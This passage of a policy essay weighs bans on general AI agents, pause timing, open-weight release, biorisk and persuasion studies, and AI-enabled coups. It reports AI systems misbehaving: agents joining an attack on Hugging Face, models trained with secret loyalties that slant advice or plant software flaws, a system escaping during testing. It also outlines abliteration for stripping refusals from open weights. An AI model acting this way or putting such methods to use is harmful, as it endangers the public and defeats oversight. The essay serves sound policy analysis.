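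Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the ban in steps. If they let effective computation triple each year, developers would need about six years to use up the 800-fold increase, and regulators could halt the increases at any point. MIRI's limits on chip production and research would also leave developers less to catch up on. The AI Futures plan mostly avoids the problem by letting development continue slowly throughout. Lifting a ban gradually would require the same inspections as the ban itself, when many governments and companies will be eager to end them.

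A permanent ban would have to be enforced forever, and enforcement would get harder if training kept becoming more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, in five years a project that now needs 1,000 H100s would need about four. MIRI warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It doubts that anyone could monitor them all and thinks doing so would be morally wrong. Limits on research could keep training from becoming that efficient, but they would have to last as long as the ban and apply in every country.

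A permanent ban would also last only as long as its political support. A later Congress could repeal an American ban with an ordinary law. Baker and colleagues' conclusion that governments probably can't prevent any particular capability indefinitely applies to such a ban too. The ban would probably still delay superintelligence by a long time, but its supporters need a plan for what to do if it starts to fail. Aguirre's "at least for a while" is vague, but it commits governments to less than a date or a permanent ban would, which leaves room to adapt.

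A pause would also help only if people used the time for the right work. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough, and wants to allow for decades. Some of its leading figures expect even careful researchers to need help. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have proposed a treaty of unlimited duration and suggested creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition. They would have to be born and grow up first, which alone would take decades.

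### The case against a long delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the risks of superintelligence, makes the strongest case against waiting that long. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease. Everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure aging.

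His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Even if it added only 20 years to the average, the limit would be 33%.

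The comparison with never building it is most relevant to a permanent ban. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. Let P be the current risk of catastrophe, m₀ the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance of dying with it. In the simplest version of this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than

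m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The first term is what people lose by dying before superintelligence arrives. A remaining life of 40 years gives an m₀ of 2.5%, and one of 1,400 years gives an m₁ of about 0.07%. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

The best delay depends heavily on how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it halves each year, four years is enough. If it falls by only 2% each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years, except when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

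His model therefore supports a delay in many cases, and the longer delays it supports are fairly close to the one in the AI Futures plan. The model conflicts more with the 20 years proposed in *A Narrow Path* and the decades proposed by MIRI.

Several replies support a longer delay. The simplest version assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.75%, because death rates are low among the young. At that rate, if the risk were 50%, waiting one more year would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only 0.3 percentage points. This effect would shrink as people now alive grew older. Tool AI that saved lives in the meantime would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom finds that the best delay gets longer if people care less about the distant future than about the next few years.

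The biggest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. In the preface to the online version, Bostrom says he left them for later work and that they matter for an overall judgment. His 2003 work shows that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction, because the lives of everyone who might ever exist outweigh the losses from waiting. People who give even moderate weight to future generations would reach a very different answer from the 97% limit.

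The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and puts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the accelerating side. A reader in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper expects people to quote its model in favor of speed even though it leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. A reply defends the model as one part of a larger moral view. That is a reasonable use of it, but governments shouldn't treat the 97% figure as an acceptable risk. The figure comes from an average in which a 3% chance of living 35 times as long makes up for a 97% chance of immediate death, and few people would accept that gamble for themselves, let alone for everyone else.

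Bostrom also favors a different order of steps. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During the pause, researchers could study the real system, and would probably learn more from it than from weaker models. MIRI wants to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train. Bostrom's pause would depend far more on security inside the companies. If someone stole the weights or the system escaped during testing, the pause would end before researchers had learned much.

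## Open weights and the spread of capabilities

Many developers publish their models' weights on purpose, which has much the same result for a tool-only rule as theft. OpenAI was able to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If it had published the weights, it could have shut down only its own copies.

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban some, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute. China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026). Many are presumably repeat or automated downloads, but nobody could find and delete every copy.

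The safeguards that remain in the weights are easy to remove. A user can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, or use a method called abliteration, which needs almost no training. In abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's AI testing center, warns that users can get around an open model's safeguards no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts. In some cases the model has few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten CAISI tasks that involved building working attacks.

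Anyone who has the weights of a strong general model can run it in a loop and make it an agent. A developer who releases such a model as a tool therefore can't ensure that it stays one.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. It compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the strongest open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score.

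On cyber tasks, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October, so the gap may no longer be narrowing.

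The engineer Sebastian Raschka found a much shorter lag, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, which summarizes his analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Most other open models were two to six months behind.

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. CAISI found a similar problem with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

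The gap also depends on the kind of work. In a November ranking based on users' blind votes, the highest Chinese model was Kimi K3, in 22nd place, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It scored 39 points below the leader, which means users would prefer the leader only about 56% of the time. But a test of professional tasks in finance, law and other fields is more relevant to a rule about agents, and there the open model DeepSeek 4.1 Flash completed 5.4% of the tasks, less than half of the 12% that Claude Opus 5.5 completed, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026).

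### What people can download and run

Most of the leading open models come from China, though American and French companies also publish some. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released Large 4 in the same week as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Developer and country | Weights released | Size or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
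| Ergo | Amazon, United States | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion parameters |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion parameters; a server with about eight Nvidia data-center chips |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | November 2026 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | June 2026 | CAISI ran it on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train |
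| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | One data-center chip |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a file of about 1.56 terabytes, too large for most home computers, but a small company could rent a suitable server. Huawei says its own chips could run the model from the day of its release. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

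DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause in the American bill would not have stopped its development, but MIRI's limit, which is roughly a tenth as high, would have.

### If general agents became illegal on 1 January 2027

Suppose every country bans general agents on 1 January 2027. The following timeline depends on several assumptions:

- Large companies obey, so they withdraw their closed agents and release no stronger open models.
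- Copies of published weights stay available somewhere.
- H100 chips run at half their top speed, rent for $3 an hour and have enough memory for the job.
- Each year, chips provide 1.3 times as much computation per dollar, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If the ban slows research, algorithms improve by only 1.5 times a year.

If open models trail closed ones by two to eight months, the best open model available that day would be about as capable as the best closed models of May to November 2026. Two months is the shortest of the estimates above, and eight is double Epoch AI's estimate of four.

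| Date | What someone outside the large companies could do | Approximate cost of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Run an open model as an agent | Rent for one server |
| Within days | Remove its refusals | Little more |
| Within days | Distill it into a model with 32 billion parameters | $1,300 |
| Mid-January 2027 | Train DeepSeek V4-Pro further, with 0.1% of its original compute | $16,000 |
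| During 2027 | Train an equivalent of DeepSeek V4-Pro from scratch | $16 million at the start of the year |
| January 2029 | The same | $1.1 million to $4.3 million |
| January 2031 | The same | $70,000 to $1.1 million |

The fine-tuning figure assumes the same share of training compute that Toolformer needed to learn to use tools. DeepSeek V4-Pro can already use tools, so a user could instead spend the money teaching it a particular kind of work. The fine-tuning would take about two weeks on sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

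In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. Repeating this for one student model would take 16 H100s about 27 hours if each example has 5,000 tokens and the student sees it once, excluding the compute needed to produce the examples. A student rarely surpasses its teacher at what it was taught, so distillation mostly allows existing abilities to run on cheaper hardware. The ban would prevent new distillation from closed models, but not from open ones or from outputs that people had already saved.

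The consumer-hardware trend suggests that by January 2028 a home computer could run an agent as capable as the best closed models were on the day of the ban. But that trend relied on companies steadily releasing better small models. Without those releases, reaching that point would probably take longer.

Costs could also fall faster than the table assumes. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly above Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 1/86 of the training compute. The scores are too uncertain to show which model is better, and the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat a steady threefold improvement as the worst case.

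### Restricting release

Aguirre warns that users can probably strip the safety measures from open models, which implies that a regulator should judge such a model as if it had no safeguards. Inspectors would test a version with the refusals removed, in a good scaffold. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 left in place the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model, and CAISI describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

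Governments could also restrict the release of model weights by risk tier. Publishing the weights of a strong chat assistant would move it from RT-2 to RT-3 in Aguirre's tiers, because anyone could then make it autonomous, whereas publishing AlphaFold's weights would not create an agent. Limits by tier would therefore in effect ban the release of strong general models but exempt narrow and weak ones.

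China's draft export rules come closest to a limit of this kind. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list and required companies to register relevant exports from that day, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) explains that the draft's thresholds for AI models include 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten.

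China's draft AI export controls may not restrict open release much. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises easier procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the parameter threshold, 19 days after the announcement. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

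A milder rule would delay release. AISI values the current lag because it gives network defenders time to prepare, and a legal minimum of a year would give them longer. Regulators could also watch how customers used the closed version first. A delay makes sense for cyber risks that defenders can fix, but it does less for a tool-only rule, because agents would still be released a year later.

### Making weights harder to misuse

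Developers can try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by filtering its training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did with knowledge of biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant material. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods applied after training, with no measured loss of other abilities.

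That is a large improvement, but the attack still took little compute. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or seven hours on one H100. A determined group could use far more than that. It would also need the missing material, which may be harder to get than the compute.

Tencent has since tried filtering on a much larger model, Hy4, with 770 billion parameters. The company says it removed instruction in cyberattacks from the training data, and its own security teams reported no prominent risk from the model's attack skills, according to CafeF. These results need outside confirmation, ideally from testers who try to train the skills back in.

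Filtering training data is poorly suited to limiting a model's autonomy. A developer can identify documents about viruses, but the ability to plan and carry out long tasks comes from code, instructions and ordinary reasoning throughout the data. Removing all of that would also make the model useless as a tool.

### Controlling the chips that run the models

Governments could let people keep the weights but restrict large-scale inference. Data centers would have to identify their biggest customers and report groups of agents above a certain size. This would work best against a company or government that wanted to run millions of agents, because that would take many chips.

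It would miss smaller operations. AISI estimates that giving one agent 100 million tokens to attempt its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running 700 agents, the number that joined the Hugging Face attack, would cost about $830 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That model was much weaker at this task than the other two, but 700 agents using GLM-5.2 would still cost only about $32,000.

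A lower threshold would cover more of the hardware that can run open-weight models. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, provide about as much computing power as 18 H100s, slightly above the point where MIRI would start monitoring. But gpt-oss-120B needs only one chip, which would fall below that point. Governments would also need China's cooperation, since the food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

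### The case for open release

A rule against open weights would have drawbacks. Several companies can host the same open model, and competition among them pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. The paper recommends that American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

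Customers of open models also depend less on a few firms. They can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model their business relies on. Singapore's national AI program built Sea-Lion V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models make it harder for a government to control access to information.

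Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to a model's weights. Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while responding to OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt within a week, but a hospital can't.

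These benefits are strong reasons to leave narrow and weaker models open. They are less persuasive for models near the frontier, because regulated access could give customers some of the same benefits and an open release could not be undone.

### Whether small actors defeat a ban

Opponents sometimes argue that a ban is pointless if it can't stop a small group with a downloaded model. Whether this objection holds depends on what the ban forbids. A law against all general agents would fail this test immediately, because the agents already exist and cost little to run. It could still stop companies from selling agents to hospitals and banks, but it couldn't guarantee that no one would run them.

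A ban on stronger systems would be easier to enforce. If the best closed model on 1 January 2027 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the earlier extrapolation suggests, reproducing it would cost about $6.7 billion at the rental price assumed above. On the timeline's assumptions, the cost would fall to $1 million after about six and a half years, or 13 years if the ban slowed research. A system that needed ten times as much computation would take roughly two to three years longer to reach the same price. Until the price fell that far, inspectors would mainly have to watch projects with thousands of chips, and small groups would have weaker agents.

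A frontier ban could work even though people have already downloaded existing models, but it would have to stop companies from publishing the weights of ever stronger ones. One release would give everyone a system that would otherwise cost billions of dollars to build. In March 2025 Aguirre noted that Meta planned to build AGI and release it openly.

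## Misuse and concentration of power in a world of tool AI

Even if governments succeed and companies sell only tools, a tool that does what people ask is only as safe as the people using it. Today, someone who wants a chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to commit a crime. Aguirre warns in Keep The Future Human that tool AI could give a great many people the same expertise, along with a loyalty that hired chemists might lack.

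### How much a chatbot helps in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this worry. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone, without written instructions, on tasks that model how someone would make a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half could use the internet but not chatbots. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters.

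Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). More of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

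These results are fairly reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which may partly explain why the chatbots didn't help more. Their summary shows a mid-2025 model choosing the wrong DNA fragments and a 2026 model choosing the right ones. Newer models may therefore have removed one obstacle, even for users who are no more skilled, though better models might not change much if the participants mainly lacked hands-on skill.

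A more recent trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's own model or Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because it was small and designed to compare the two models with each other, and Reflection acknowledges that the results aren't statistically significant.

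Chatbots help much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with chatbots 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

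A novice fails to use much of what a passive model can offer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Trials of complete beginners may therefore leave out the people a tool would help most.

If more people could make a weapon, there would not necessarily be more attacks. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term survival, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise, and Amodei fears that AI could now supply it. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial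 found a fivefold benefit from chatbots. The benefit estimated from the 2025 trial is well below fivefold.

Some dangerous biology tools would also be legal under almost any version of the ban. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes genome models that helped researchers design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, and notes that a fairly small model can do this. These models are narrow and need little computation, so neither the triad nor a compute cap would stop them. Britain has responded with an AI Biosecurity Lab, backed by £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND, an American research organization, recommends several layers of defense, including limits on access and screening of the materials an attacker would need.

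### Which harms need an agent

An AI that only gives advice can contribute to a biological attack because a person can carry out the steps. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

Agents can do more of the work than passive models, however. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every agent beat the median expert at all three tasks. But a person could ask a passive model for similar robot code and then run it, so a ban on agents would remove less of this danger than it seems.

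| Harm | What a passive model can provide | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Advice for someone who does the laboratory work | Control of laboratory equipment |
| Hacking | Attack code for a person to run | Attacks on many targets without waiting for instructions |
| Scams and propaganda | Messages for a person to send | Thousands of conversations at once |
| Fake images | The images | Automatic distribution |
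| Surveillance | Sorted recordings and messages for officials to read | Further investigation without an official |

A ban on general agents would probably help most against hacking. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a criminal using a passive model would have needed many accomplices to work at that scale. The ban would help least against fake images, because a narrow image generator can make them. To address fake images, Aguirre suggests laws against AI that impersonates people and labels that show where content came from.

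### Persuasion depends on speed and volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a conversation. AI moved their opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

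In a fourth experiment, which involved real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Requiring a person to approve every reply might therefore remove much of the advantage, but perhaps not all of it, because the experiment limited length and speed together, and a campaign worker could still approve long messages.

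Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. One conversation is unlikely to decide how someone votes, but a company whose assistant talks with people every day has many more chances to influence them.

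Accuracy is a more lasting problem. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making false claims, and these were about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could go to whoever has the best models, or to the companies that build them and decide what they argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals.

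### Ruling without other people's cooperation

Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Obedient AI could make such refusals matter less.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the risks from AI workers that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, AI that someone has trained to have secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. A ban on general agents would reduce some of these risks much more than others.

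Restricting AI to tools would help most against the threat of a loyal AI workforce, because people would still have to approve the AI's work. But a ruler might need far fewer people than before. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989. If software that sorted letters and recordings let each official do the work of 20, 4,500 officials would be enough, and a ruler could choose them for their loyalty. Such software would not have to be general or autonomous, so it could be in the same tier as AlphaFold under Aguirre's scheme.

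AI models could also have secret loyalties under the ban. A passive model can't act on its own, but if every ministry consults it, it can slant its advice toward whoever trained it. A coding tool could leave flaws in a government's software for its maker to exploit. Human approval would be a weak defense, since Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands they reviewed.

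Restricting AI to tools could widen or narrow access to the best systems, depending on how governments write the rules. A compute cap would stop the richest company from getting ahead simply by training larger models, so several rivals might reach the same limit, though some would still use their computation much more efficiently than others. If governments also banned open weights and issued few licenses, only a handful of organizations could have the best permitted tools.

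Workers can also withhold cooperation by striking. Aguirre expects AI to fully replace far fewer jobs if governments block AGI, but still thinks large job losses are probable over a period of years. To spread the gains, he suggests governments could put some of their tax revenue from AI companies into a fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to everyone.

### Exemptions for armies and intelligence agencies

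Lawmakers often exempt the organizations best placed to use AI to seize power. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. If a tool-only rule had the same exemption, hospitals couldn't use general agents but a security service could. This might be worse for the balance of power than no rule, because nobody outside the government would have comparable systems.

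Even without the exemption, Aguirre's tiers would allow a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself, provided it had registration, audits and an approved safety case. Such a drone may be autonomous and expert, but it is narrow. He would deal with life-and-death decisions by extending existing law, and says current AI isn't trustworthy or secure enough for weapons and command systems. Instead of a race to AGI, he wants an American "Apollo project" to develop secure chips, software with proven properties and AI for science.

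Exemptions would also undermine a treaty. A military data center running 10,000 H100s at half their top speed would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, and other countries would have no way to know whether it had. A narrower exemption could let agencies keep their uses of AI secret but require them to declare their chips and obey the same limits. Inspectors with security clearance could verify compliance for a domestic legislature, but a rival government would have much less reason to trust them.

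### The case against giving anyone this power

Enforcing the ban would create a new kind of power, because someone would have to decide who may buy chips and which models may run.

Large companies would have an advantage from the start. Suppose a safety case and its audits cost $5 million. That is 0.05% of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but all of it for one with $5 million. The larger company also has the money to wait a year for approval, and it employs many of the experts a regulator would consult. It has good reason to support rules that its rivals can't meet.

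A system for enforcing tool-only use would also be useful for surveillance. To check that customers use models only as tools, inspectors need records of commands and approvals, and sellers may have to monitor how people use their products. A government could use the same records to learn what journalists, lawyers and opposition parties ask their assistants.

Metered licenses would go further, because a chip would stop working unless the authorities renewed its license. An official could let the license of a newspaper critical of the government expire and cite safety as the reason. Some of the plans would also give a few people or countries great power. The American bill would give the head of one department full access to companies' data centers and the power to redefine "advanced" AI. MIRI's treaty would give the United States and China a veto over its main decisions, while members tried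 to keep AI chips from non-members.

These powers would outlast the people who designed them. A 20-year ban covers five American presidential terms. If each term carried an independent 10% chance of abuse, the chance of abuse in at least one would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). AI tools would make abuse easier because a small, loyal staff could run the surveillance. Critics can reasonably argue that a program meant to keep humans in control of AI could help a small group gain power over everyone else.

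Aguirre replies that AGI and superintelligence would concentrate power even more, whether in companies, governments or the AI itself. That is a good reason to accept some risk from regulators, but only for people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a ban. It also doesn't justify a badly designed system.

### Safeguards and how far anyone has tried them

One way to limit abuse is to divide the key that signs chip licenses among several holders. If k of n holders have to sign, it takes k of them to issue a wrongful license and n − k + 1 to block a license by refusing. With five holders and a threshold of three, either kind of abuse takes three people. Raising the threshold to four would make wrongful licenses harder to issue, but would let just two holders cut off a user. This is still only a proposal for AI chips, but the internet's domain name system has used a similar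 method since 2010. At least three of seven trusted officers must take part before anyone can use the master key that secures the system.

Inspectors could also collect measurements that don't reveal what users write, such as a chip's power use, or run confidential tests that report only a pass or fail. Researchers have tried power monitoring on small numbers of chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests with Anthropic. These methods could help enforce a compute cap with little loss of privacy, but they are much less suitable for a tool-only rule, because enforcing one depends on detailed logs.

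Public and non-profit development would make people less dependent on a few companies. Aguirre cites Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as the kind of organization he wants, but says real-world experiments in public-interest AI are urgently needed. A few now exist, including Singapore's Sea-Lion, a public project, though it is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Swiss public institutions released their own model, Apertus, in 2025. Non-profit status doesn't guarantee independence, since Mozilla has long received most of its income from Google, a competitor. A government's own model also gives people little protection against that government.

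Aguirre proposes giving AI assistants a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's, to put users' interests ahead of the company's. Such an assistant could check a campaign's claims or warn its user about manipulation. The idea is mostly untried, and Aguirre expects assistants to become less loyal by default. The duty would also need limits, since a completely loyal assistant would help its user plan a crime. Aguirre would restrict assistants according to their use and risk, but then somebody other than the user has to set the restrictions.

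Open weights are the simplest protection against a regulator that abuses its power, because a newspaper with its own copy of a model doesn't need anyone's permission to run it. Aguirre doubts that open weights spread power much, pointing out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. But market share may be the wrong measure, since an alternative can protect people who lose access to the main products even if few others use it.

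### "Probably, in principle" manageable

In March 2025, Aguirre judged that tool AI is "probably, in principle" manageable if people have the will to manage it and can coordinate. His judgment also depends on tools staying comparable in power to the most advanced systems of that time.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial a few months later, with models only somewhat stronger than those he had in mind, and the results support him. But the condition no longer holds. Within a year of his writing, METR found that leading models could complete tasks several times longer than earlier models could. The newer models also give better laboratory advice, which is another sign that evidence from 2025 may understate the danger.

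Aguirre's plan wouldn't bring tools back to the 2025 level. His cap would allow models with 50 times GPT-4's training compute, and better algorithms would make models under the cap stronger each year. To meet his condition, regulators would need to set a much lower cap, keep reducing it, and take away tools that people already use. If they let tools improve instead, defenses such as DNA screening would have to improve at least as quickly. Aguirre doubts that more powerful systems would make the tools easier to manage, unless people handed over control and trusted that things would turn out well. That is a good argument against building AGI to solve the problem, but it doesn't show that people can manage the tools of 2026.

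## Earlier bans on the dangerous form of a useful technology

Advocates of tool AI also cite historical precedents. Aguirre writes that people have already set firm limits on nuclear technology, weapons of mass destruction, environmentally destructive processes and the bioengineering of humans. In each case, governments tried to forbid a technology's most dangerous form and allow the rest. Five such bans are old enough to judge, and their results are mixed.

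### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists 189 member countries on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention restricts germs and toxins according to their purpose. Members may not develop, make or keep them in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. This rule doesn't restrict medicine, and it doesn't need updating when scientists discover a new germ.

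However, purposes are hard to see, and the convention has no inspectors. Members report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. They can ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but any permanent member can veto the request. In 2024 the convention had a support staff of three, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

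The United States ended its offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to build a large new one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The Soviet government then signed the Biological Weapons Convention anyway. Its secret weapons organization, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes how the program used new genetic techniques to try to defeat other countries' vaccines and antibiotics.

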